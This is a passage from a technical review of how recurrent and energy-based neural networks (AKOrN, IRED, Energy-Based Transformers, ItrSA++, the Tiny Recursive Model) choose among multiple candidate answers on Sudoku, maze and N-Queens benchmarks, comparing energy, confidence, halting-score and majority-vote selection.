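AKOrN's accuracy depended more on the number of coordinates per oscillator than on the projection. When this number was reduced from four to two, as close as the network gets to the original Kuramoto model, it solved 0.3% of the easier test boards and none of the harder ones. Leaving out the projection lowered accuracy only slightly on the easier boards, and from 51.7% to 45.0% on the harder ones.

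### Results on the harder boards

The researchers trained AKOrN on the 9,000 easier boards and tested it on the 18,000 Sudoku-hard boards. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of exact accuracy on Sudoku-hard across networks trained from different random starting weights.

| Steps per run | Runs per board | Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | none | 16.6% ± 2.1 |
| 128 | 1 | none | 51.7% ± 3.3 |
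| 128 | 100 | lowest energy at the last step | 74.0% ± 5.6 |
| 128 | 100 | lowest energy summed over all steps | 81.6% ± 1.5 |
| 128 or 512 | 4,096 or 1,000 | lowest energy summed over all steps | 89.5% ± 2.5 |

A single run of 128 steps solves all the easier test boards, so selection cannot improve accuracy there. The energy settles after about 32 steps on these boards but keeps falling for longer on the harder ones, which fits the large gain from running the network for eight times as many steps as in training. A control network that reapplied an ordinary attention layer without oscillators gained less from extra steps. Doubling its steps to 32 raised its accuracy on the harder boards from 14.1% to 34.4% but lowered it on the easier boards from 99.7% to 95.7%.

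Choosing the run with the lowest final energy out of 100 adds another 22 points. IRED, which unlike AKOrN was trained to produce an energy, scored 62.1% on the same boards, so AKOrN's lead depends on this selection.

Summing the energy over all steps adds nearly eight more points without any extra runs. The researchers observed this gain but didn't derive it from theory. One likely reason is that the energy goes up and down from step to step, so the value at the last step depends partly on when the run stops, and summing evens this out. The sum also favours runs that reach a low energy early. If one run gets to −22,300 after 30 steps and stays there, while another only drops to −22,310 shortly before the end, the sum selects the first run even though the second has the lower final energy. Kubo and colleagues later did better still on this network by choosing the most confident grid instead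 of the one with the lowest energy.

The table also shows that the oracle accuracy is at least 81.6%, meaning that at least that share of the boards had a correct grid among their 100 runs. The paper doesn't report how many of the other boards had a correct grid that wasn't chosen and how many had none.

In the paper's plot, the accuracy of energy voting keeps improving as the number of runs grows to 4,096. Wrong grids with a lower energy than every correct one must therefore be very rare on most of the boards energy voting solves. If even 1% of the runs on a board ended in such a grid, the chance of avoiding them all in 1,000 runs would be about 1 in 23,000.

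### Two descriptions of the largest budget

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* gives two incompatible settings for its 89.5% result. The caption of the results table in the main text lists 128 steps and 4,096 runs per board, while the full table in the appendix lists 512 steps and 1,000 runs. Both the ICLR 2025 version and the later preprint from May 2025 contain this discrepancy. The plot of accuracy against the number of runs fits the main text, since it uses 128 steps and extends to 4,096 runs, but the appendix is just as specific.

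The total computation is nearly the same whichever one is right. 128 × 4,096 is 524,288 steps per board, and 512 × 1,000 is 512,000. Either way, the network used about 40 times as much computation as it did for the 81.6% result and scored eight points higher. The paper gives 33.4 milliseconds for one pass over 100 boards. If that timing is for the 16 steps used in training, half a million steps take about 11 seconds per board.

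The discrepancy matters when deciding how to divide a budget between longer runs and more restarts. The result shows that half a million steps can reach 89.5%, but not whether those steps were split into 4,096 short runs or 1,000 runs four times as long.

### Removing the rotation term

Energy voting failed in the most informative experiment, in which the researchers removed the rotation term Ω_i x_i from the network and repeated the tests on the harder boards.

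| Test | With rotation | Without rotation |
|---|---|---|
| one run, 16 steps | 16.6% ± 2.1 | 16.6% ± 2.2 |
| one run, 128 steps | 51.7% ± 3.3 | 49.6% ± 3.3 |
| lowest final energy of 100 runs, 128 steps | 74.0% ± 5.6 | 46.8% ± 9.0 |

The two networks are about equally accurate in single runs. Choosing the lowest-energy run out of 100 raises the accuracy of the network with rotation by 22 points and lowers that of the network without rotation by about three. If energy were unrelated to correctness, this rule would be the same as choosing a run at random, and the expected accuracy would be that of a single run, 49.6%. For the network without rotation, choosing by energy is therefore about as good as choosing at random, or slightly worse.

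The loss of three points could be due to chance. If each figure is an average over five networks, as in the paper's main results table, the standard error of the difference is about four points. The gap between 74.0% and 46.8% is nearly six standard errors, so the missing gain is real. The standard deviation rises from 3.3 to 9.0 when answers are chosen by lowest energy, which suggests that the rule helped some of the networks without rotation and harmed others, even though they differed only in their random starting weights.

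The contrast was smaller in an earlier version of the paper, where choosing by final energy gave 61.1% ± 14.7 with rotation and 46.8% ± 9.0 without it. Single runs were equally accurate in both versions, so the improvement to 74.0% must come from the selection step. The paper also doesn't report how the network without rotation performs when the energy is summed over all steps. Summing helped the original network, so it might also recover some of the gain lost without rotation.

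The paper also plots histograms of the final energies for ten boards with each network. Each histogram covers many runs on one board, with correct and wrong grids in different colours. Correct grids tend to have low energies with rotation, but without it low energy doesn't reliably indicate correctness, so the lowest-energy run can easily be wrong. Ten boards out of 18,000 are only an illustration, and they come from the boards on which some runs were right and others wrong. According to the earlier version, every run was wrong on about 30% of boards.

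As expected, energies are not comparable between boards. With rotation, they range from roughly −20,800 to −23,500 across the ten boards, but runs on the same board typically differ by only a few hundred.

The researchers' explanation is that the rotation keeps the oscillators from getting stuck in bad minima, which are stable states with wrong answers. This is plausible but incomplete. If the network got stuck much more often without rotation, its single runs should be clearly worse, but they are only two points worse. Getting stuck at a high energy wouldn't hurt the selection either, because the rule would discard those runs. The explanation works only if the wrong states have energies as low as the correct ones, and it doesn't cover why removing the rotation would cause that.

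The couplings could also be responsible, since the two kinds of network were trained separately and so differ in their learned couplings as well as in the rotation. The rotation term isn't part of E, so it can affect the energy only through the states the oscillators reach and the couplings learned in training. Switching off the rotation in a trained network could help to separate these two effects, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

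Whatever the reason, nobody could have predicted the difference from the accuracy of single runs or from the energy formula, which is the same for both networks. Only checking the energies against known solutions could show that one was useful and the other was not.

### Networks with a better-founded energy

The researchers tested two networks that are built to lower an energy, where the energy might be more useful. One of them, the Energy Transformer, which another group introduced in 2023, uses a symmetrized form of attention to guarantee that its updates lower an energy. It solved 1.0% of the easier boards and none of the harder ones.

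The other design was a symmetrized AKOrN. In ordinary attention, how much one cell influences another depends on a *query* computed from one and a *key* computed from the other, and the message passed is a *value*. The symmetrized network used the same weights for queries and keys, and symmetric weights for values. With 16 steps, it solved 84.6% of the easier boards and 1.4% of the harder ones, compared with 99.8% and 16.6% for the normal AKOrN. The symmetrized network's figures exclude one network that got stuck during training.

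Symmetrizing the weights brings AKOrN closer to the conditions of the proof but doesn't fully meet them. Attention divides the influences on each cell by their total, so that they add up to one. This total can differ between cells, so two cells can still influence each other by different amounts. The couplings also still change as the oscillators move.

Both symmetrized designs failed before the selection stage because they *underfit*, meaning they didn't learn even the training boards well. Almost none of their candidate grids were correct, so no rule for choosing among them could have helped, and the paper reports no energy voting for either design. The restrictions that guarantee an energy made the network much worse at Sudoku, but the results don't show how well a guaranteed energy ranks answers. The paper also reports that AKOrN performed better without symmetric couplings on every task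 the researchers tried.

A falling energy would not be enough for good selection in any case. The proof is only about energy falling from step to step within a single run, but choosing among runs requires that those ending in correct grids finish with lower energy than those ending in wrong ones.

### The comparison with majority voting

The researchers devote only one sentence to majority voting, which they equate with averaging the predictions from different runs. They found that averaging didn't improve the answers, but they give no figure and don't specify whether they were comparing it with a single run or with energy voting. The earlier version of the paper plotted the accuracy of both averaging and energy voting, but the published plot shows only energy voting.

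Averaging predictions also differs from majority voting over complete grids. The network predicts a probability for each digit in each cell, so averaging most naturally means averaging these probabilities over all runs and then taking the most probable digit in each cell. This treats the 81 cells separately and can produce a grid that no run produced.

Voting over complete grids can succeed where averaging fails, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the network runs five times and is equally sure of its digits in every run. If two runs produce the correct grid and the other three produce three different wrong grids, a vote picks the correct grid, which has two votes while each of the others has one. But if the three wrong grids share the same wrong digit in even one cell, averaging fills that cell incorrectly and the board counts as a failure. If instead all five grids are wrong, but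 no two are wrong in the same cell, averaging gets every cell right, while any rule that picks one of the five grids fails.

A vote over complete grids might do quite well on this network. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so every correct run produces the same grid, while wrong runs can produce many different ones. The correct grid can therefore win with a small share of the runs, unless the network keeps returning to the same wrong grid. The paper's figures show that choosing the lowest energy beats a single run by a wide margin, but not whether it beats this kind of vote.

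## Models trained to output an energy

AKOrN was trained only to fill in grids, and its energy was a by-product. Other models are trained to output an energy E(x, y), and they answer a question x by searching for a y with low energy. This energy should work better for choosing among answers, because these models are trained to give correct answers the lowest energies. The evidence that it works better is mixed so far.

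### Searching downhill

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, introduced a model of this kind named IREM. An answer in IREM is a list of numbers, such as the 400 entries of a 20 × 20 matrix. The search starts from random numbers and repeats the step

y ← y − λ ∇E(x, y)

The gradient ∇E points in the direction that raises the energy fastest, so subtracting it moves the answer toward lower energy. λ sets the step size, and the search ends when the energy stops changing.

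During training, the model takes five of these steps, and the loss is the squared distance between the result and the correct answer. The loss doesn't include the value of the energy. The researchers differentiate it through the search to update the network's weights. Five steps may not reach an energy minimum, so running more steps later could make answers worse. To prevent this, the researchers stored earlier results in a *replay buffer* and started some of the training searches from them. This reduced the error on a shortest-path task from 0.049 to 0.029.

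Their theoretical argument is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. The 3-SAT problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of three-variable conditions, or *clauses*, all hold. An energy that counts the violated clauses is quick to compute, but finding a solution takes exponential time in the worst case under a standard conjecture. This shows that 3-SAT has a perfectly reliable energy that is quick to compute, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

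IREM did well on numerical tasks. When it added matrices with larger entries than those in training, its mean squared error was 0.0021, compared with 0.70 for a network without an energy. On the matrix tasks, answers further from the correct one also tended to have higher energies, as selecting answers by energy requires. IREM did less well when answers were discrete. In a later test, it solved 93.5% of the easier Sudoku boards but only 24.6% of those in Sudoku-hard.

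### A series of smoothed landscapes

If energy is pictured as height, the possible answers form a landscape, and a search for the lowest point can get stuck in any hollow. To address this, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, introduced IRED, which learns ten landscapes ranging from very smooth to sharp. The search takes several steps on the smoothest landscape, then starts from the result on the next one. It keeps a step only if the step lowers the energy.

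Training combines two losses. For the *denoising loss*, the researchers shrink the correct answer y\* slightly and add random noise ε:

ỹ = √(1 − σ²) · y\* + σε

Each landscape has its own noise level σ, which is higher for smoother landscapes. The loss ‖∇E(x, ỹ) − ε‖² trains the gradient to match the noise, so that a step downhill removes some of it. Unlike IREM's loss, this one doesn't require differentiating through the search, which makes training faster and more stable.

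The denoising loss shapes the slopes around the correct answer, but it doesn't ensure that this hollow is deeper than others far away. The *contrastive loss* therefore compares the energy E⁺ of the correct answer with the energy E⁻ of a corrupted copy:

−ln( exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻)) ) = ln(1 + exp(E⁺ − E⁻))

The loss is 0.69 when the two energies are equal, 0.05 when the wrong answer's energy is 3 higher than the correct answer's, and 3.05 when it is 3 lower. Reducing the loss raises the wrong answer's energy relative to the correct answer's.

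On Sudoku-hard, taking several steps per landscape instead of one raised accuracy from 45.1% to 59.7%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 62.1%. In some of the remaining failures, an invalid board has a lower energy than the correct solution. A longer search or more restarts cannot fix these cases, because the lowest-energy board is wrong. IRED follows only one candidate per puzzle, so its results don't show how well its energy would choose among 100 candidates, as AKOrN's energy did.

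### Energy-Based Transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language, video and images. An ordinary transformer reads a text and outputs, in one pass, a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) reads the text and a guess about the next token, and outputs the energy of the pair.

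The guess is a probability distribution over all 50,277 tokens, and it starts out random. The model averages the tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities in the guess, and feeds the result to the transformer as if it were the next token. It then computes the gradient of the energy and adjusts the guess to lower the energy. The versions built for longer searches were trained with two or three of these steps.

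As in IREM, the researchers differentiated through the search, which requires second derivatives. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the final guess gives to the actual next token. Training with two steps takes about 6.7 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer of the same size. The researchers avoided a contrastive loss because the number of wrong answers whose energy it must raise grows exponentially with the size of the answer. To shape more of the energy landscape, they used a replay buffer, added random noise to the steps, and varied the size and number of steps.

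In what the paper calls *self-verification*, the model starts from several random guesses, runs the search on each and keeps the result with the lowest energy. Each candidate is a distribution for one token rather than a complete answer.

### How much self-verification added

The researchers measured the effect on text by *perplexity*, which is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i )

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of n actual tokens. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1/44 would have a perplexity of 44, so lower is better. Besides ordinary web text, the tests covered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension (SQuAD), elementary arithmetic questions, and *Dyck Languages*, a task about closing brackets in the right order. Gladstone and colleagues chose perplexity over accuracy because their small models rarely got the answers right.

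The table shows how much perplexity on Dyck Languages fell compared with a minimum-length search. Each row is a separately trained model.

| Training | More steps | More steps and self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| all techniques | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| no replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| no noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| fixed number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| fixed step size | −1.5% | 0.2% |

Self-verification added 11.5 percentage points in the model trained with all techniques, but nothing in the model trained without noise. According to the researchers, noise makes the training searches cover more of the energy landscape, which helps when comparing candidates but makes a single search less effective. The best result with self-verification, 18.7%, is only slightly better than the best without it, 17.2%, even though running several candidates multiplies the computation.

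On Dyck Languages, the benefit grew with the amount of training text. Choosing among five candidates lowered perplexity by 4% to 8% early in training and by 10% to 14% later. Gladstone and colleagues expect much larger gains from models trained on 1,000 times as much text, but they are extrapolating from this one benchmark and didn't see the same trend on the others. The models were also tiny. According to the paper's text, they were the smallest size it covers, with about 6 million parameters excluding the token vectors, but a table of settings lists one with 49 million.

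On ordinary web text, choosing among ten candidates early in training was hardly better than choosing between two, and occasionally worse, probably because the larger pool contained more bad predictions with very low energies. This became less common as training continued.

The paper compares self-verification with using a single candidate and with an ordinary transformer, which gives the same distribution for a token however often it runs. It doesn't compare self-verification with majority voting. The candidates are probability distributions, which are almost never identical, so a vote would have to count something else, such as each candidate's most probable token. Sampling several complete answers from an ordinary transformer and taking a vote would have been a stronger baseline, though perhaps not with models this small.

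### Selection against averaging

Zhao and Tang tested an alternative on the same candidates. They trained an EBT with 44.86 million parameters, kept it fixed and produced eight candidates for each of 33,000 web documents, which contain about 7.4 million tokens in total. The last column of the table converts perplexity into the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual tokens.

| Rule | Perplexity | Reduction | Mean probability |
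|---|---|---|---|
| first candidate | 44.189 | none | 2.2630% |
| lowest energy | 44.180 | 0.020% | 2.2635% |
| average of all eight | 44.147 | 0.094% | 2.2652% |

Averaging the eight distributions helped nearly five times as much as choosing by energy, though both effects are tiny. (The paper's main method, which gained more, builds its energies from known rules or stored text instead of using the one the network learned.)

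Averaging has a built-in advantage under this measure, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Suppose two candidates give the actual token probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. Picking one at random gives a perplexity of 5.8, and averaging them gives 5. Always picking the better one would give 3.3, so an energy that picks the better one often enough could beat averaging.

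The gain from averaging also indicates how much the candidates differed. For small differences, the gain is about half the relative variance of the candidates' probabilities, so a gain of 0.094% implies that these probabilities typically vary by about 5%. If the variation is bell-shaped and similar for all tokens, always keeping the best of eight would lower perplexity by roughly 6%. But Zhao and Tang add up each candidate's energies before comparing them, which suggests that they make one choice for a whole stretch of text. If they choose once per document of about 224 tokens, and the variation is independent between tokens, a perfect choice would lower perplexity by only about 0.4%. Choosing by energy achieved about a twentieth of that.

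This is compatible with the larger gains that Gladstone and colleagues found. Their models for these tests were trained on about 38 times as much text as Zhao and Tang's. Their largest gains came on text unlike the training data, and they chose separately for each token. Zhao and Tang's result also comes from a single trained network.

Neither experiment shows whether the lowest-energy answer is more often correct. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts every token of existing text, including punctuation, so it can improve without changing any answer. Answers can also improve with little change in perplexity. Suppose one token in a 100-token solution decides whether the solution is right. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.4 to 0.6 could turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it would lower perplexity by only 0.4%. A reduction of 0.020% could therefore include a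 useful improvement in a few decisive tokens, or none.

### Why a trained energy can mislead

Training directly constrains the energy only at the answers used to compute the loss. IRED's contrastive loss, for example, compares the correct Sudoku grid with corrupted copies, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ways to fill the grid. The energies of the rest depend on how the network generalizes, and some will be too low. A wrong answer with lower energy than the answers around it is called a *false minimum*.

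Such errors would matter less if the candidates came from a separate model, which might rarely produce the affected answers. But gradient descent moves towards low energy whether or not the answer is right, so it can lead to wrong answers whose energy is too low. Errors that make a wrong answer's energy too high do no harm. Choosing the candidate with the lowest energy cannot correct the mistake, because it relies on the same incorrect energy.

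Gladstone and colleagues argue that using one network for both jobs reduces this problem. Their training includes the search, so any false minimum that a training search falls into increases the loss, and the next update counteracts that minimum. On its matrix tasks, IRED similarly moves each corrupted answer two steps downhill before using it as a wrong example. Both methods correct only the flaws that short searches on training questions reach, so a longer search or more starting points can still find others.

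### Adding energies together

Combining several energies can also create false minima. In *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, Oarga and Du (2025) train an energy on a small part of a problem and add up copies of it to solve the whole. For the eight-queens puzzle, in which the goal is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, they train on single rows and reuse the energy for columns and diagonals. For 3-SAT, they train on single clauses.

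The search uses energy to choose among candidates at every step, not only at the end. It copies low-energy candidates, drops high-energy ones, adds noise and then moves them all toward lower energy. In 100 attempts at the eight-queens puzzle, it produced 9 valid boards with 8 candidates and 97 with 1,024. The result with the larger pool depended on using a contrastive loss in training to shape the energy. Without that loss, 1,024 candidates produced only 6 valid boards.

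Oarga and Du warn that adding many energies can give invalid answers lower totals than valid ones. For example, suppose each clause's energy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5% of the penalty for violating a clause. An assignment that violates one clause and differs from a correct assignment in most variables would then have a lower total than the correct one about 7% of the time with 91 clauses, and about 17% of the time with 218. A large problem also has many such near-solutions, and a single one with a low enough total can lead the search to a wrong answer.

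In Oarga and Du's experiments, training the combined energy further on complete problems raised the number of 91-clause problems solved from 57 to 91 out of 100. On 218-clause problems, they solved only 43 out of 100, although the answers violated an average of 0.8 clauses. Some of these failures may not be false minima. Increasing the pool from 128 to 1,024 candidates had raised the number solved from 18 to 43, so the search was probably still missing some solutions.

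*Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (2026) instead requires each individual energy to be convex, so that their sum is also convex. A convex landscape has no separate hollows in which a search can get stuck. But if two answers share the lowest energy, every blend of them has that energy too, and a blend of two correct answers is usually not an answer. Gladstone and colleagues had a similar problem training EBTs to generate images from captions. Hundreds of photographs fitted the same caption, and the models often produced blurred images, which the researchers attribute to the hollows around the individual photographs merging into one.

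## Recurrent networks without an energy: choosing the most confident answer

Most recurrent puzzle solvers don't compute an energy, either as a by-product or as a trained output. They do output probabilities, which Kubo and colleagues use to choose the most confident candidate. Some networks also have a halting score, which is trained directly to predict whether the whole answer is right.

### Why most recurrent networks have no energy

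In a downhill search like IREM's, each step changes the state z by −α∇E(z), where α is the step size. Many recurrent networks instead use

z ← z + g(z)

where g is a learned network. This is a downhill search only if g(z) equals −α∇E(z) for some scalar function E. As Kubo and colleagues point out, no such function exists in general.

If it did exist, every pair of coordinates i and j would satisfy

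∂g_i/∂z_j = ∂g_j/∂z_i

because both sides would be −α times the same second derivative of E. Changing z_j would have to affect the update of z_i exactly as much as changing z_i affects the update of z_j. In a Sudoku network with 384 numbers for each of the 81 cells, this must hold for about 484 million pairs at every state, and ordinary training does nothing to enforce it.

For example, the update g(a, b) = (−b, a) moves a state with two coordinates around a circle. No energy can decrease at every small step, because the state returns to its starting point after a full turn and must have the same energy there.

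AKOrN's steps don't exactly follow the gradient of its energy either, but energy voting still worked on it. A selection rule needs a useful score, but the network doesn't have to descend it.

### Confidence as the score

Kubo and colleagues' rule, *C-voting*, runs the network for the same number of steps from each of K random starting states. It returns the grid with the highest confidence, which is the top probability in each blank cell, averaged over those cells.

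If P_k,l(j) is the probability that run k gives to digit j in cell l, and L is the set of blank cells, the confidence is

C_k = (1/|L|) · Σ max_j P_k,l(j), summed over the cells l in L

The argument for this rule is that in a well-calibrated network, C_k is the expected share of blank cells that run k fills correctly, so choosing the run with the largest C_k maximizes this expected share.

C-voting can choose a grid that is less likely to be entirely correct than another candidate. Suppose a puzzle has 50 blank cells. Grid A has a top probability of 1 in 49 of them and 0.2 in the last, so its average confidence is 0.984. Grid B has a top probability of 0.98 in every cell, so its average is 0.98. C-voting picks A, which is entirely correct with probability 0.20. If errors in different cells are independent, B is entirely correct with probability 0.36.

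Adding the logarithms of the top probabilities would pick B. Kubo and colleagues also tried this score and found almost no difference on Sudoku-Extreme and only about 0.1% on Maze-Hard. When the probabilities are close to 1, ln p is close to p − 1, so the sum of logarithms is close to −|L| · (1 − C_k) and ranks the candidates in nearly the same order as C_k.

The argument also has a gap, because probabilities that match accuracy on average over many puzzles may not match it among the candidates for one puzzle. For example, two runs on the same puzzle can give a probability of 0.9 to different digits in the same cell, and at most one of those digits is right.

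### Confidence against energy on the oscillator network

With 4,096 runs per board, C-voting on AKOrN solved 94.4% ± 0.1 of the Sudoku-hard boards. Kubo and colleagues compare this with 89.5% ± 2.5 for energy voting, but they took that figure from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. For a fairer comparison, they also ran energy voting on their own trained network. Their plots show that C-voting is more accurate on both Sudoku-hard and Sudoku-Extreme as the number of runs grows, but they don't state energy voting's accuracy.

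The quoted figure comes from a network trained somewhat differently. Both papers list 100 passes over the training data, batches of 100 boards, a learning rate of 0.0005 and 512 numbers per cell. Kubo and colleagues also list a running average of the weights and a limit on gradient size, neither of which is listed in the original settings. Without weight averaging, another of their networks solved none of the Sudoku-Extreme boards, so some of the 4.9-point gap could come from training.

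The margins of error may not be comparable either. The ±2.5 reflects variation between separately trained networks, but Kubo and colleagues don't explain their ±0.1. If it comes from repeated sampling with one network, it excludes this variation. They also attribute the 94.4% to ItrSA++ in their introduction but to AKOrN in their experiments section.

Kubo and colleagues define energy voting by the energy at the last step. In the original experiments with 100 runs, summing the energy over all steps was nearly eight points more accurate than using the last step alone. Even the rerun may therefore show confidence beating the weaker of the two energy scores.

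Kubo and colleagues don't know why confidence does better, but suggest that it is a more direct indicator of a correct board. Training supports this idea, since it raises the probabilities of the correct digits and never uses AKOrN's energy. They report no majority vote on these candidates, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence would also beat majority voting.

### ItrSA++ and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

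Kubo and colleagues designed ItrSA++ to test whether a simpler network would work with C-voting. The network starts from random numbers. Each step mixes in the puzzle, applies attention between the cells four times, and ends with a small feed-forward network. ItrSA++ has about 3 million parameters, compared with 27 million in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

With C-voting, ItrSA++ solved 95.2% of the Sudoku-Extreme test boards and 78.6% of the Maze-Hard mazes. The published figures for HRM are 55.0% and 74.5%, but for single runs. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the network with that of the selection rule. ItrSA++ was already ahead of HRM without selection. Kubo and colleagues list 63.2% for ItrSA++ in a separate comparison of designs on Sudoku-Extreme. If that is its single-run accuracy, as seems likely, choosing by confidence added about 32 points. It added much less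 on Maze-Hard.

The gain from C-voting was also smaller for HRM itself, where adding starting states improved accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme less than it did for AKOrN or ItrSA++. HRM has one part that updates its state at every step and a slower part that updates only at regular intervals, and both normally begin from fixed states. For this test, Kubo and colleagues gave each input a random starting state, switched off early stopping and retrained the network.

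Their explanation is that HRM's design relies on a fixed starting state, so random starting states can make its updates unstable or lead to very similar runs. If all the runs end in the same grid, a selection rule can't improve the result. But this explanation is incomplete, because the modified network was both trained and tested with random starting states.

### Better calibration, same choices

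To find out how much C-voting depends on calibration, Kubo and colleagues changed the temperature T in the *softmax*, the function that turns a cell's raw scores s_j into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(s_j/T) / Σ_i exp(s_i/T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The most probable digit in each cell stays the same, so the candidate grids don't change, but a different grid may have the highest mean confidence.

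Suppose a puzzle has two blank cells with two possible digits each. At T = 1, one grid has top probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 (mean 0.795), and another has 0.80 and 0.78 (mean 0.79), so the first narrowly wins. At T = 0.5, the means become 0.85 and 0.93, so the second wins.

Such reversals hardly mattered in the experiment. The researchers measured calibration by the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. This error was smallest at T = 2, so the unadjusted probabilities were too high. But C-voting depends only on how the candidates rank, and with 16 starting states, the share of correct cells stayed almost the same at every temperature tested.

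### Confident mistakes in mazes

On Maze-Hard, the problem is how confidence ranks the answers. Kubo and colleagues ran ItrSA++ from 32 random starting states on individual puzzles and compared the confidence of right and wrong answers. The confidence of wrong answers varied widely between starting states on Sudoku-Extreme, but on Maze-Hard confidence was tightly clustered even for wrong answers.

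Confidence rose with the number of steps on both Sudoku and mazes. It stayed low in Sudoku runs that ended in a wrong grid, but wrong answers in mazes did not show this lower confidence. If every starting state leads to an equally confident answer, picking the most confident one is little better than picking at random.

### The Tiny Recursive Model and its halting score

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, replaces HRM's two parts with one small network f. It has two layers and 5 to 7 million parameters, depending on the version. It keeps an *answer state* y, which a final layer turns into the grid, and a *reasoning state* z, which it never turns into an answer. As Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, describes it, the network repeats two updates:

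- z ← f(x + y + z), six times
- y ← f(y + z), once

Three rounds of these updates make up one *supervision step*, so called because training compares the grid with the correct answer after each step. A standard run has 16 supervision steps, so it applies f 336 times.

The halting score q is a weighted sum of some of the numbers in y, plus a constant. The sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

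s = 1 / (1 + exp(−q))

During training, the penalty is −ln s if the current grid is entirely correct and −ln(1 − s) if it contains any error. This makes s an estimate of the probability that the whole grid is right, whereas C-voting's confidence is an average over cells. Training uses s to decide when a puzzle has been solved and can be replaced with a new one, but standard tests don't use it.

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) tested how well this score separates right answers from wrong ones on 100 puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles that includes Sudoku and several grid-shading puzzles. By the end of the runs, q averaged about +6 for correct answers and −6 for wrong ones, which correspond to s of 0.998 and 0.002.

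### Choosing the highest halting score

To get different answers from TRM, the Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model (PTRM) adds Gaussian noise to the reasoning state before each supervision step, runs the network K times and returns the grid with the highest q. It uses the trained TRM unchanged.

The noise has to be added to the internal state. Sghaier and colleagues also tried drawing each cell's content at random from the output probabilities of a single run. With 100 draws, this only raised oracle accuracy on their Pencil Puzzle Bench validation set from 81.2% to 81.5%, compared with 96.0% for 100 noisy runs. The halting score couldn't have ranked those draws, because it depends on the internal state, which is the same for all of them.

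On one puzzle that TRM normally fails, 8 of 100 noisy runs reached the correct answer, while the other 92 stayed in the same region of wrong states. Selecting by halting score can find a correct answer this rare, but majority voting fails if more than eight of the stuck runs end in the same wrong grid.

The table gives the results for different tasks, in percent. The last two rows score the same candidates in two ways.

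| Task | Runs | One run without noise | Majority voting | Highest halting score | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil Puzzle Bench, validation | 100 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| N-Queens, 10 × 10 | 20 | 82.4 | 80.9 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| N-Queens, 16 × 16 | 20 | 48.1 | 43.1 | 75.5 | 82.1 |
| Maze-Hard, recorded path only | 100 | 83.8 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 95.7 |
| Maze-Hard, any shortest path | 100 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 98.0 |

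On Sudoku-Extreme, choosing answers by halting score raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75% with 100 runs of 64 supervision steps, close to the oracle accuracy of 99.06%. Majority voting does just as well on this benchmark. In a smaller test with 25 runs on each of 1,000 puzzles, both rules reached 98.5% at their best noise levels.

The vote does worst on N-Queens, where the task is to complete a board so that no two queens attack each other. Many boards have several valid completions, so correct runs split their votes, while wrong runs often give the same output. The most common wrong output is the starting board with no queens added. The halting score rates each candidate separately, so the number of runs that agree doesn't affect it.

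This effect is clear when the boards are grouped by the number of queens already placed. On 16 × 16 boards with five queens given, the median puzzle has 81 solutions. The vote solved 3.7% of these boards, and the halting score solved 66.8%. With at least 11 queens given, the median puzzle has one solution, and the vote solved 98.6% of the boards and the halting score 99.0%.

### Where the halting score fails

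Maze-Hard is the only task in the table where majority voting beats choosing by the halting score. PTRM's headline result of 87.0% on this task is the accuracy of majority voting. Compared with a single run without noise, an oracle would have gained 11.9 points, but the halting score gained only 0.7.

Part of the problem is that Maze-Hard records only one correct path per maze. Counting any shortest path as correct raises TRM's accuracy by seven points, so more than two fifths of its apparent failures were valid answers. Some of the confident mistakes that Kubo and colleagues found in mazes may also have been valid. The halting score is also trained to count an equally short path as an error.

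This doesn't explain everything, because the halting score remains 6.7 points below the oracle after the correction. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the score works less well when answers are hard to check. Mazes would fit this explanation, since confirming that a path is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, while a Sudoku grid needs only a check of its rows, columns and boxes.

Too much noise also makes the score unreliable. On Sudoku-Extreme with 25 runs, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the accuracy of halting-score selection from 98.5% to 80.0%. Oracle accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the runs still produced a correct grid for most of the lost puzzles. The vote's accuracy never fell more than four points below its peak. A likely reason is that the halting score was learned on runs without noise, and strong noise produces unfamiliar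 states in which a wrong grid can get a high score and be selected, though such grids barely affect the vote.

Sghaier and colleagues also turned the halting score s into an energy, E = −ln s, and used gradient descent to move the network's internal state toward lower energy while adding noise. This was no more accurate than adding the same noise alone. The score ranked finished answers well, but following its gradient didn't help the network find them.

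### Deciding when to stop

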